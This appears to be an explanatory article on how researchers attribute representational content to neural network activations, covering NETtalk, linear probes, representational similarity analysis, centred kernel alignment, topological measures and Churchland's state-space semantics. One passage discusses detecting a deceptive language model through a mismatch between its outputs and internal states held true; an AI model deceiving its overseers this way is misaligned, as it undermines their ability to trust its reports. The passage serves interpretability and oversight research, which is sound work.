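# Attributing representational content to neural networks from the structure of activity across many units

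## What does it mean for activity across many units to represent something?

NETtalk is an artificial neural network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained it on words paired with their phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. After each word, a learning rule adjusted the network's connections to reduce its errors. The researchers had assigned fixed meanings to the input and output units, but not to the 80 units between them. After training, the patterns of activity across those 80 units fell into two separate groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers still disagree about what would make it true that the network represented the difference between vowels and consonants.

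### Units, layers and activation space

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number for each input, called its activation value. NETtalk, for example, takes a window of seven letters and produces the phoneme for the middle one. Its input layer has 203 units, in seven groups of 29, with one group for each position in the window. Within each group, a single unit switches on to mark which letter, punctuation mark or word boundary is in that position. The output layer has 26 units. Of these, 21 are mostly for features of articulation, such as voicing or vowel height, and five are for stress and syllable boundaries. Between the input and output layers is a hidden layer of 80 units, which has no direct contact with the text or the speech.

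A hidden unit works by weighted addition. Unit $i$ takes the activation value $s_j$ of each input unit, multiplies it by the weight $w_{ij}$ of the connection between them, and sums the results into a total $E_i$. A fixed function then squeezes this total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-E_i}}$$

Training changes the weights and nothing else. The standard version of NETtalk has 18,629 of them, counting an adjustable threshold for each unit.

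For any one input, the activation values of the 80 hidden units form a list called the layer's activation vector. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) describes the usual geometric picture, in which each activation vector is a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per unit. With two units, this space would be like a sheet of graph paper, and the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) would lie near each other in one corner. With 80 axes, as with two, the distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences along each axis.

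Sejnowski and Rosenberg used this distance to look for order in the hidden layer. For every pairing of a letter with a sound (such as the letter c with its sound in "cat"), they averaged the hidden vectors over the training words in which the pairing occurred, which gave them 79 points. A clustering procedure then joined the nearest points into groups, and the groups into larger groups, until they formed a single tree. The main fork separated vowels completely from consonants. Further down, the tree grouped vowels by letter and consonants more by sound. Three networks that started from different random weights produced the same tree, apart from details, although their final weights were completely different.

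The split between vowels and consonants had a source in the training targets, which already set vowels apart because some output units stood for vowel height. One hidden unit also responded only to vowels. But most hidden units took part in several regularities at once, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units in different networks that had the same function, although they did find the same groupings.

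Current language models are transformers, which are far larger but can be described in the same way. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Each layer includes an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small network with its own hidden layer. The hidden units of these blocks are the transformer's neurons. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests using the residual stream at one layer and one position in the text as the activation vector.

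### Vehicle and content

A road sign is a piece of painted metal that represents a bend ahead. Philosophers distinguish in the same way between vehicle and content in minds and machines. The vehicle is the physical state or pattern that represents something, and the content is what it represents. The content determines when the vehicle is correct or mistaken. In NETtalk, the candidate vehicle is some pattern of activity across the hidden units, and the candidate content is *vowel*.

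Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that machine-learning researchers tend to blur two meanings of "feature". The word can refer to something in the network, such as a unit or a direction in activation space, or to a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Once we distinguish these meanings, we can ask separately which contents a network has and which parts of its activity carry them.

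"Representation" is also used loosely. In much machine-learning writing, every intermediate pattern of activation counts as a representation, whatever it does. In this sense, NETtalk had representations before training, when its weights were random, so calling a pattern a representation explains nothing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues for a narrower notion that can explain why a system behaves reliably when conditions change.

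NETtalk gives some reason to want an account of what it means for activity across many units to represent something. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on 1,000 common words, got 77 percent of phonemes right across a dictionary of 20,012 words, nearly all of them new to it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the standard network's weights amount to about 80,000 bits, compared with nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary, so a network of that size is too small to store the words one by one. It must have learned something about English spelling, and we would like to be able to say what.

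### What an observer can decode

The rings of a tree carry information about its age. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses the example to show how cheap information is: it takes only a lawful connection between two things, and no system has to do anything with it. The standard measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows $Y$. The measure is symmetric. If NETtalk's hidden layer carries information about vowels, then vowels carry exactly as much information about the hidden layer, and nobody would say that the letter a represents the state of NETtalk. Content takes something more.

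Researchers often look for information in a network with a linear probe, a small classifier separate from the network. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher collects activation vectors, labels each with the property of interest (vowel or consonant, say) and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activation values for each label and pick the label with the largest sum. With two labels, this amounts to drawing a flat boundary through activation space. If the probe also does well on vectors left out of its training, the activations contain the information in a form that a very simple mechanism could extract.

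A failed linear probe proves less than a successful one because information can be present without being linearly decodable, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses. Non-linear probes have recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. But a more powerful probe may itself learn the task instead of finding the answer in the network, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) mentions.

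Even when the simplest probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the activity may include leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, which they consider false. It holds that if one can decode some information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents it. Some of their best evidence comes from vision. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from a region called MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. A classifier will use any difference between two conditions,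 including accidental ones that arise from how the data reach it.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the trouble to a confusion about who receives the signal. In a thermostat, a wire carries current to a heater. An engineer who measures the current might conclude that "current on" stands for "heat on". But suppose the heater changes state each time a current passes. Then the same current has a different significance, and no measurement of the wire alone would reveal it. For activity in the brain the receiver that matters is the rest of the brain, and the experimenter is a bystander.

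In an artificial network, an experimenter can change the activity directly and see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten objects in simple synthetic images. Such a network keeps a vector for each patch of the image, plus an extra one, the CLS token, that gathers the overall result. In the final layers, a linear probe could recover the total count from the vector of a single object patch with over 90 percent accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced such vectors with the corresponding ones from an image with a different count, a method called activation patching, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, by contrast, probes did poorly on the object patches, yet swapping in one object's vector from a two-object image made the network answer "two" for an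 image that contained only that object.

Part of the final-layer result follows from the architecture. A standard vision transformer computes its output from the CLS token, so patch vectors in the final layer cannot affect that output. The result still matters because it shows that a researcher can attach a probe where the network itself has no connection.

The same argument has a geometrical version in NETtalk. Its 26 output units receive 26 weighted sums of the 80 hidden values, so a hidden vector can move along at least 54 independent directions in activation space without changing the output. A probe could still detect differences along those directions. The difference between vowels and consonants can't lie wholly along them, since the two need different outputs. But a tree built from distances over all 80 axes doesn't show how much of each distance affects the output.

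A pattern of activity has a particular content only if the network's later processing depends on what supposedly carries that content, whether the pattern itself or its relation to other patterns. Harding treats this kind of use as one of three criteria for representation, alongside carrying information and being able to misrepresent. Yetman illustrates a similar requirement with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets, not the ink.

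### Why content requires the possibility of error

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations from information on the grounds that only representations can be false. Tree rings, for example, carry information but cannot be wrong. If a drought disturbs them, they then carry information about the drought.

That is a problem for the simplest theory of content, on which a pattern represents whatever causes it. Suppose that one pattern in NETtalk's hidden layer occurs for vowels and occasionally for the y in "yes". On the simple theory, the pattern means *vowel or that sort of y*, because both cause it, so it is always correct, even though we would like to say that it means *vowel* and that the y is an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry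 Fodor published a first version of one well-known reply in 1987. Applied to this case, his idea is that the y causes the pattern only because vowels do, while vowels would cause it even if the y did not.

For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. One of Harding's invented examples is a language model that rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. NETtalk's real errors could also fit this definition. It commonly confused the "th" of "thesis" with that of "these", two sounds that differ only in voicing. If the hidden vector for the "th" of "these" lay among those for the unvoiced sound, and the output layer produced the unvoiced sound as a result, then the vector misrepresented the sound, though it still carried plenty of information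 about the letters in the window.

Yetman doubts that error belongs among the criteria for representation. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right. So the correctness of a representation does not by itself explain success or failure. That seems right, but the second map still gets most of Toronto wrong, and a map can only be wrong if there is a way for it to be right. Yetman's argument therefore counts against using error as a diagnostic test, but not against the idea that whatever has content could be mistaken.

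### Two ways of assigning content

Suppose that NETtalk's hidden layer meets all these conditions. A researcher still has to decide which vehicle gets which content.

One way to assign content to a pattern of activity is to go unit by unit. The researcher finds the inputs that activate each unit most strongly, takes what they have in common as the unit's content, and builds the pattern's content out of the contents of its active units. Shea calls this the microfeatural assumption. It is correct by design for NETtalk's output units, and early work on image classifiers suggested that single units might encode *red* or *vertical edge*. It has trouble with polysemantic units, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, so their contents become long lists of alternatives joined by "or". Shea also objects that such contents rarely carry over to another network trained on the same task,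 and that adding or removing a single unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer.

The alternative is to consider how whole activation vectors are positioned relative to one another. A vector then counts as representing a vowel because it lies near the vectors for other vowels and far from those for consonants, and no single axis has to represent anything. The vehicles of content might be clusters of points, as Shea proposes, or the distances themselves, which researchers collect in a table called a dissimilarity matrix.

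Researchers who inspect units one at a time are likely to miss different things from those who map activity across many units. Lie detection is an example. Williams and colleagues discuss the hope of catching a deceptive model by finding a mismatch between what it outputs and what it internally holds true. Early studies did decode the truth of statements from language models' activations, but the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that the probes generalised badly, and that an internal state is not a belief unless it drives behaviour that fits its content. Inspecting single units could miss a distinction spread thinly across hundreds of them. Mapping the whole arrangement could reveal a clean division between true and false statements that the model's later layers don't use, and a lie detector built on that division would measure something that doesn't affect what the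 model does next.

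## How is the similarity structure of activations measured?

Sejnowski and Rosenberg's tree for NETtalk summarised thousands of distances between averaged hidden vectors. Researchers now usually work with the distances themselves. Their standard method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain activity to computational models and behaviour. Laakso and Cottrell had compared small artificial networks in a similar way in 2000.

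Kriegeskorte and colleagues faced the problem that two systems rarely have matching parts. A brain scanner records activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels, a model has units, and nobody knows which voxel corresponds to which unit. Two networks trained from different random weights pose the same problem. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher measures how far apart the responses to different inputs are within each system and then compares the two sets of distances, so the parts don't need to be matched.

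### Building a dissimilarity matrix

The researcher first chooses a set of inputs and records the activation vector that each one produces in the layer of interest. They then choose a distance. The most familiar is the Euclidean distance from the previous section,

$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the activation values of unit $i$ for the two inputs. With $n$ inputs there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and their distances fill the dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, which has one row and one column per input.

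Suppose that a layer with two units, Network 1, responds to four objects as follows: cat (1, 0), dog (1, 1), car (5, 0) and lorry (5, 1). The first unit separates animals from vehicles by a wide margin, and the second separates small things from large ones by a narrow margin. The dissimilarity matrix is:

| | cat | dog | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.12 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 4.12 | 4 |
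| **car** | 4 | 4.12 | 0 | 1 |
| **lorry** | 4.12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because each object is at zero distance from itself. The matrix is also symmetric, which leaves six separate distances.

A different distance can give a very different table. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors at the origin, not on their lengths:

$$d_{\cos}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

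In Network 1, the vectors for cat and car point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0. The distance between cat and dog is 0.29, so by this measure the vector for cat is more similar to the vector for car than to the vector for dog.

Cosine distance depends on where the origin is, and researchers often move the origin by mean-centring. They subtract each unit's average over all the inputs, which is 3 for the first unit here and 0.5 for the second. Cat becomes (−2, −0.5), dog (−2, 0.5) and car (2, −0.5). The cosine distance between cat and car is now 1.88, close to the maximum of 2, and that between cat and dog is 0.12. Euclidean distances don't change, because centring shifts every point by the same amount. Anyone who reports cosine distances should therefore also report whether they centred the activations.

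Neuroscientists have often used correlation distance, which is one minus the Pearson correlation between two activation vectors. It equals cosine distance after subtracting each vector's own mean across the units, which differs from centring each unit across the inputs. A known weakness is that if a layer barely responds to two inputs, their vectors are mostly noise and hardly correlate, so the inputs come out far apart even though nothing in the layer distinguishes them.

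### What the distances leave out

Network 2 is Network 1 with its activation space rotated by 45 degrees. Cat is now at (0.71, 0.71), dog at (0, 1.41), car at (3.54, 3.54) and lorry at (2.83, 4.24). All six Euclidean distances are unchanged. In Network 1, a threshold of 0.5 on the second unit separates the small objects (cat and car) from the large ones (dog and lorry), but no single threshold on either unit does so in Network 2. The first unit's values increase in the order dog, cat, lorry, car, and the second unit's in the order cat, dog, car, lorry, so large and small objects alternate on both units.

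The activations in Network 2 still differ by size. The second unit's value minus the first's is 0 for cat and car, and 1.41 for dog and lorry. But a researcher who inspected the units one at a time would probably conclude that the network had two vehicle detectors and no size detector.

The distances survive because a rotation or reflection multiplies every activation vector by a matrix $Q$ for which $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix $I$, and a translation adds the same vector $\mathbf{c}$ to each of them. The added vector cancels when we take the difference between two points, and then $Q$ cancels too:

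$$\|(Q\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c})-(Q\mathbf{y}+\mathbf{c})\|^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y})^\top Q^\top Q\,(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|^2$$

Swapping two units is a reflection, so reordering the units doesn't change the distances either. Conversely, if two layers of the same size give the same Euclidean distances for a set of inputs, some combination of rotation, reflection and translation maps one set of points onto the other. The distance matrix therefore captures everything about the points' arrangement except how they lie relative to the axes and the origin.

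Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, describe the same relation in terms of tuning, the way a single cell's response varies with some property of the stimulus. The tuning of all the cells determines the distances, but many different sets of tuned cells give the same distances. In one of their examples, where a population of cells encodes the orientation of an edge, shifting and rotating the population's activity patterns changes every cell's response profile but not the dissimilarity matrix.

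Whether this loss matters depends on what one wants to know. A linear probe in effect projects the points onto a line. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the full distance matrix captures the information available in any such projection, provided that noise is equal in all directions. Size is therefore as easy to extract from Network 2 as from Network 1, and a unit in the next layer could extract it with weights of −1 and +1.

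### Comparing two matrices

To compare two networks, the researcher gives both the same inputs and lists the distances from each matrix in the same order, leaving out the diagonal and the duplicate half. The RSA score is the correlation between the lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_k (d^X_k - \bar d^X)(d^Y_k - \bar d^Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (d^X_k - \bar d^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (d^Y_k - \bar d^Y)^2}}$$

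Here $d^X_k$ is the distance between the $k$-th pair of inputs in network $X$, and $\bar d^X$ is the average distance in that network. The formula is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two lists are related by a rising straight line. Networks 1 and 2 score 1, and would still score 1 if we doubled every activation value in one of them. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, defines RSA more generally, letting the researcher choose one function for comparing inputs within a network and another for comparing the resulting lists.

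Network 3 shows how much the second choice can matter. It groups the objects mainly by size: cat (1, 0), dog (5, 0), car (1, 1) and lorry (5, 1). Cat and car are now 1 apart, as are dog and lorry. Cat and dog are 4 apart, as are car and lorry. Cat and lorry are still 4.12 apart, as are dog and car, because each pair differs in both kind and size.

The Pearson correlation between the distances of Networks 1 and 3 is about −0.44. The Spearman correlation, another common choice, replaces each distance with its rank before correlating, and it gives +0.5. The same two pairs are furthest apart in both networks, but their distance is only 0.12 more than the next largest, which has little effect on the Pearson correlation. In ranks, however, the step from 4 to 4.12 is as large as the step from 1 to 4.

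Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because brain scans may distort distances in unknown ways, leaving only their order trustworthy. That reason is weaker for an artificial network, whose activations we can read exactly. In this example, the Pearson correlation seems the better measure, since the positive Spearman score depends on a gap of 0.12.

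The choice of inputs matters just as much. If the only inputs were a cat and a lorry, the distance between their activations would be 4.12 in both networks, and nobody could tell from it that one network groups inputs by kind and the other by size.

### Comparing a matrix with a template

The second matrix can also come from a hypothesis about how the activations are structured. Nili and colleagues call this a model RDM. To test whether a language model arranges the days of the week in a ring, for example, a researcher might define the distance between two days as the fewest steps between them around the ring. Sunday and Monday would then be 1 apart, and Monday and Thursday 3.

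For the four objects, a template for kind assigns a dissimilarity of 0 to two animals or two vehicles, and 1 to an animal and a vehicle. Its Pearson correlation is above 0.99 with Network 1's dissimilarities and −0.47 with Network 3's. A template for size gives the reverse, −0.47 with Network 1 and above 0.99 with Network 3.

Network 1 carries information about size, since its second unit marks size perfectly. The score is negative because the two templates are correlated at −0.5, as two objects of the same kind in this set always differ in size. A template's score reflects how much a distinction contributes to the distances relative to everything else that affects them. A linear probe would find both distinctions in both networks, so a probe and a template can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer even when both work correctly.

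Simple templates can also score too well. A template for kind contains many ties, because it assigns the same distance to every animal–vehicle pair. Nili and colleagues tested the effect of ties in a simulation with 92 activity patterns, whose true distances they knew, and 12 simulated subjects with added noise. When they used the Spearman correlation, two templates made only of categories significantly outscored the true matrix. When they used $\tau_A$, a version of Kendall's rank correlation, the true matrix scored highest. $\tau_A$ is the number of pairs of distances that have the same order in both matrices, minus the number that have opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs, including ties. Tied pairs therefore add nothing to a template's score. For Networks 1 and 3, eight of the 15 pairs of distances agree, four disagree and three are tied, so $\tau_A$ is 4/15, or about 0.27.

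### Testing against chance

A standard significance test for correlations assumes independent data points, but the entries of a dissimilarity matrix are not independent. If the vector for cat changes, so does every distance that involves cat. Researchers therefore use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels of the inputs in one matrix, moving each row together with its column, and recalculate the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows what correlations to expect when the inputs in the two matrices don't correspond. If the actual correlation exceeds nearly all of these, chance is an unlikely explanation.

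This test cannot give a significant result with four objects. There are 24 ways to order four labels, and four of them leave Network 1's matrix unchanged because its points form a rectangle. Even the perfect match between Networks 1 and 2 would therefore occur by chance one time in six. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven inputs, since six allow only 720 orderings, and their software requires 20 inputs for this test.

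They also regard a significant result as "a very low bar", because many different templates will account for part of the structure in a matrix. Comparing several templates is more informative. Shuffling labels is the wrong test for this comparison, because it simulates unrelated matrices rather than two templates that fit equally well. Researchers usually use the bootstrap instead, repeatedly drawing new sets of inputs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and checking how often one template still fits better than the other.

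### Centred kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers more often report centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced to the comparison of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams calls its linear version the de facto standard in machine learning, though the literature contains well over 30 competing measures.

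To calculate linear CKA, the researcher stacks one network's activation vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, so that each column belongs to one unit, and does the same for the other network in $Y$. They then mean-centre every column, which amounts to multiplying each matrix by $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. The score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

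where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1.

The top of the fraction looks like a comparison of units. It multiplies each unit in one network by each unit in the other across all the inputs, and adds up the squares. But Kornblith and colleagues point out that it is equal to a comparison of inputs:

$$\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij}$$

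The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the dot product (the sum of the products of matching activation values) for every pair of inputs. It resembles an RDM, but its entries measure similarity instead of dissimilarity. CKA is the cosine similarity between two of these similarity matrices.

For Networks 1 and 3, linear CKA is 32/257, or about 0.12. Both networks carry the same two distinctions, but the distinction that accounts for most of the variation in Network 1 accounts for very little in Network 3. Without centring, the score would be 0.54, because all the activations are zero or positive. Every pair of objects therefore has a zero or positive dot product, which makes any two such networks look alike.

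RSA and CKA usually give different numbers, and researchers long treated them as separate tools. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Alex Williams, 2024) showed that they are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. This step subtracts the average of each row and each column from the matrix of squared Euclidean distances, then adds back the overall average. The result is exactly −2 times the matrix of centred dot products, so the cosine similarity between two matrices centred this way is linear CKA.

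How the distances are compared can also change the result. For Networks 1 and 3, the Pearson correlation between the six squared distances is −0.40, while CKA computed from the same squared distances is 0.12. The correlation leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix and subtracts the average of the other entries. CKA includes the diagonal, where any two networks agree. The diagonal makes up a quarter of the matrix with four inputs, but only a thousandth with 1,000.

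### Which differences should a score ignore?

Linear CKA, like Euclidean distances, stays the same when a network's activations are rotated, reflected or translated. It also stays the same when they are all multiplied by a common factor. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure, gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Swapping the units of Network 1, then making one range four times as wide and the other a quarter as wide, produces Network 3, apart from a shift that centring removes. CCA would therefore score the two networks as identical.

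There is a case for ignoring whether a layer's activations are stretched more in some directions than others, because applying the inverse transformation to the next layer's weights leaves the network's output exactly the same. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge this, but they prove that when a layer has at least as many independently varying units as there are inputs, every measure that ignores such stretching gives the same score whatever the activations are. They also argue that how much activations vary along each direction is meaningful, because training by gradient descent is sensitive to it and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of greatest variation. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers in such networks where earlier measures failed.

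The proof is a strong practical reason not to use CCA on wide layers with few inputs. The argument about training is less conclusive for questions of content. It gives a reason to expect large distances to matter, but small ones can matter too, because the next layer can have large weights for a direction in which the activations vary only slightly.

### Noise and current software

Distances calculated from noisy measurements tend to be too large. Noise moves each activation vector in a random direction, and in a space with many axes, most directions are nearly perpendicular to the line between any two points. Noise therefore increases the distance between them more often than it reduces it. Even two inputs with identical true vectors will appear to be some distance apart.

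Random error is a constant problem with brain scans. An artificial network normally produces the same vector each time it receives the same input, but averaging over examples reintroduces sampling error. If researchers estimate a vector for Monday from 100 sentences and one for Thursday from ten, Thursday will seem too far from all the other days, and even the order of the distances may be wrong.

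The current Python toolbox for RSA, an open-source package called rsatoolbox, offers distance estimates without this bias. One of them, the crossnobis estimate, needs two independent sets of measurements:

$$\hat d^{\,2} = (\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{y}_1)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}_2 - \mathbf{y}_2)$$

The subscripts mark the two sets, and $\Sigma$, which describes how noise varies and correlates across units, is used to give noisy directions less weight. Errors in the first set are unrelated to those in the second, so their products average to zero. If two true vectors are identical, the estimate is slightly negative about as often as slightly positive. The toolbox's developers advise keeping the negative values, since replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias.

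CKA has similar problems. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that common corrections account for having too few inputs but not for recording only some of the units. This affects comparisons with brains more than comparisons between artificial networks, where researchers can record every unit. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes an alternative that uses the same centred matrices but measures the distance between them. The squared distance can be estimated without bias. Unlike CKA, however, the distance changes if all of one network's activations double.

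### Keeping only the topology

Some hypotheses predict how points are arranged but not the exact distances between them. If the days of the week form a ring, Monday should lie between Sunday and Tuesday, but the ring could be stretched or bent. Topological measures record which points are neighbours and whether the points form clusters or loops, and discard most of the exact distances. A simple neighbourhood measure, used in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), is the share of each input's nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. If only the single nearest neighbour of each input is counted, Networks 1 and 3 score zero, since the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in one and the car in the other.

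Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose a compromise called topological RSA. The researcher sets a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$, and transforms every distance $d$ in the matrix:

$$\mathrm{GT}_{l,u}(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le l \\ \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & \text{if } l < d < u \\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge u \end{cases}$$

With $l = 1$ and $u = 4$, Network 1's matrix becomes the template for kind, with 0 within each kind and 1 between kinds. The result would be the same if the vehicles were ten times further from the animals. Lin and Kriegeskorte argue that little is lost, because very small distances are mostly noise, and inputs that are already easy to distinguish don't become easier to distinguish when they are further apart.

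Tests of topological RSA used brain scans from 24 people who viewed 62 images, and ten copies of an image classifier trained from different random weights. The task was to identify which brain region or network layer a matrix came from, using matrices from the other people or copies. Topological RSA did about as well as ordinary RSA, and the versions closest to ordinary RSA did better when there was a lot of noise. So much of the distance information seems unnecessary for telling layers apart, but discarding it did not improve accuracy. The discarded information can also matter for other questions. For example, a visual system might devote more of its activation space to horizontal and vertical edges than to slanted ones, but a purely topological description would show the same loop whether or not it did.

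Ordinary RSA can almost completely miss differences in topology. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar (2025) sampled 1,000 points from the surface of a torus, the shape of a hollow doughnut, and flattened them into a ring. A torus has two independent loops, one around the hole and one around the tube, while the flat ring has only the first. The Spearman correlation between the dissimilarity matrices for the two shapes was still 0.986.

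Their alternative uses persistent homology. The researcher links all points within a certain radius of each other, gradually increases the radius, and records when each cluster, loop or hollow appears and disappears. Features that last over a wide range of radii probably reflect real structure in the data, while those that last over only a narrow range may be noise. In Network 1, the four objects merge into two clusters at a radius of 1 and into a single cluster at 4. A loop around the rectangle also appears at 4 and disappears at 4.12, when diagonally opposite points are linked.

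Network 3 gives exactly the same record, although its two clusters are small things and large things instead of animals and vehicles, because the record of radii contains no labels. Brown and Farivar count this as an advantage because it allows comparisons between experiments that used different stimuli. Researchers can trace a loop back to the inputs that form it, but unless they do, they will know that two networks share a shape but not whether the same things occupy the same places in it.

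## Can networks with different units share the same contents?

The three NETtalk networks grouped letters and sounds in the same way although their units did not match. Did they also represent the same things? A similar question arises for people, who can share a thought although no two brains have the same wiring. In *Neurosemantics* (2009), Paul Churchland, a philosopher who took much of his evidence from small artificial networks, says that matching concepts with the same meaning across people is a perennial problem. He thought we could do this using the distances between activation vectors. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against him in a series of exchanges between 1992 and 1999.

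### Concepts as places in activation space

Churchland's theory, state-space semantics, identifies a concept with a region of activation space. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, place the concept's prototype, its most typical instance, at the centre of the region. One of Churchland's main examples was a network that Garrison Cottrell and a colleague had trained on photographs to tell faces from other scenes, men from women, and eleven people from one another. According to Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, faces occupied one region of the hidden layer's activation space, with separate parts for men and women, and a point halfway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to a face of ambiguous gender.

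*Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) explains that Churchland meant the theory to cover not just recognition but thinking in general, which he treated as the transformation of activation vectors. On his account, we can guess well from incomplete evidence because a network can produce the right output from a noisy or partial input.

In the early form of the theory, each axis had a meaning. Churchland described a colour space, for example, in which each axis stood for a range of wavelengths and a colour's position along the axes fixed its content. Cottrell's network fit this microfeatural assumption poorly. When researchers worked out which input would activate each hidden unit most strongly, they got patterns spread over the whole face, not recognisable features such as a nose.

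Churchland revised the theory in 1998. In the passage that Shea quotes, a point's content no longer depends on the axes, but on its position relative to all the other contentful points in the space and its causal relations to stable, objective features of the environment. The points of Networks 1 and 2 from the previous section differ only by a rotation of 45 degrees. Their vectors for "cat" had different contents under the old theory because the activation values were different, but they have the same content under the new one, provided that cats cause both. The causal condition is needed because any four things with the same pattern of similarities as these four objects would fit the same four points.

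He also suggested a way to measure how similar two networks are. The researcher finds the prototype of each category in both networks, joins the prototypes with lines, and compares the lengths of matching lines:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{average}\left[\frac{|AB - A'B'|}{AB + A'B'}\right]$$

Here $AB$ is the distance between prototypes $A$ and $B$ in one network, $A'B'$ is the matching distance in the other, and the average is over all pairs of prototypes. The measure has serious faults. If we treat the four objects as prototypes, Networks 1 and 3 score 0.6, although one groups them by kind and the other by size. Network 1 and a copy of it with every activation value doubled score only 0.67, although their points form the same shape. Townsend compared this formula with the distance correlation that Cottrell had developed with the philosopher Aarre Laakso, found that the two can give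 conflicting results, and preferred the correlation. Churchland based his argument on Laakso and Cottrell's results.

### Fodor and Lepore's objections

A worry about holism underlies the dispute. Holism is the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. If your concept of a dog depends on your concept of a light bulb, two people who differ about light bulbs mean different things by "dog". Fodor and Lepore thought that holism would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible, and that a theory on which content depends on position among other contents could not avoid holism.

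Their 1992 argument was about dimensions. We can call two concepts similar because of their positions only if they are in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions, and for a theory of meaning, this requires dimensions with the same meaning. Suppose two networks both put a face at (0.8, 0.3), but the second axis stands for nose width in one network and for the weight of the face's owner in the other. The matching numbers are then no evidence that the contents match. So we must decide whether two dimensions mean the same before we can decide whether two concepts do, and that was the kind of question the theory was supposed to answer.

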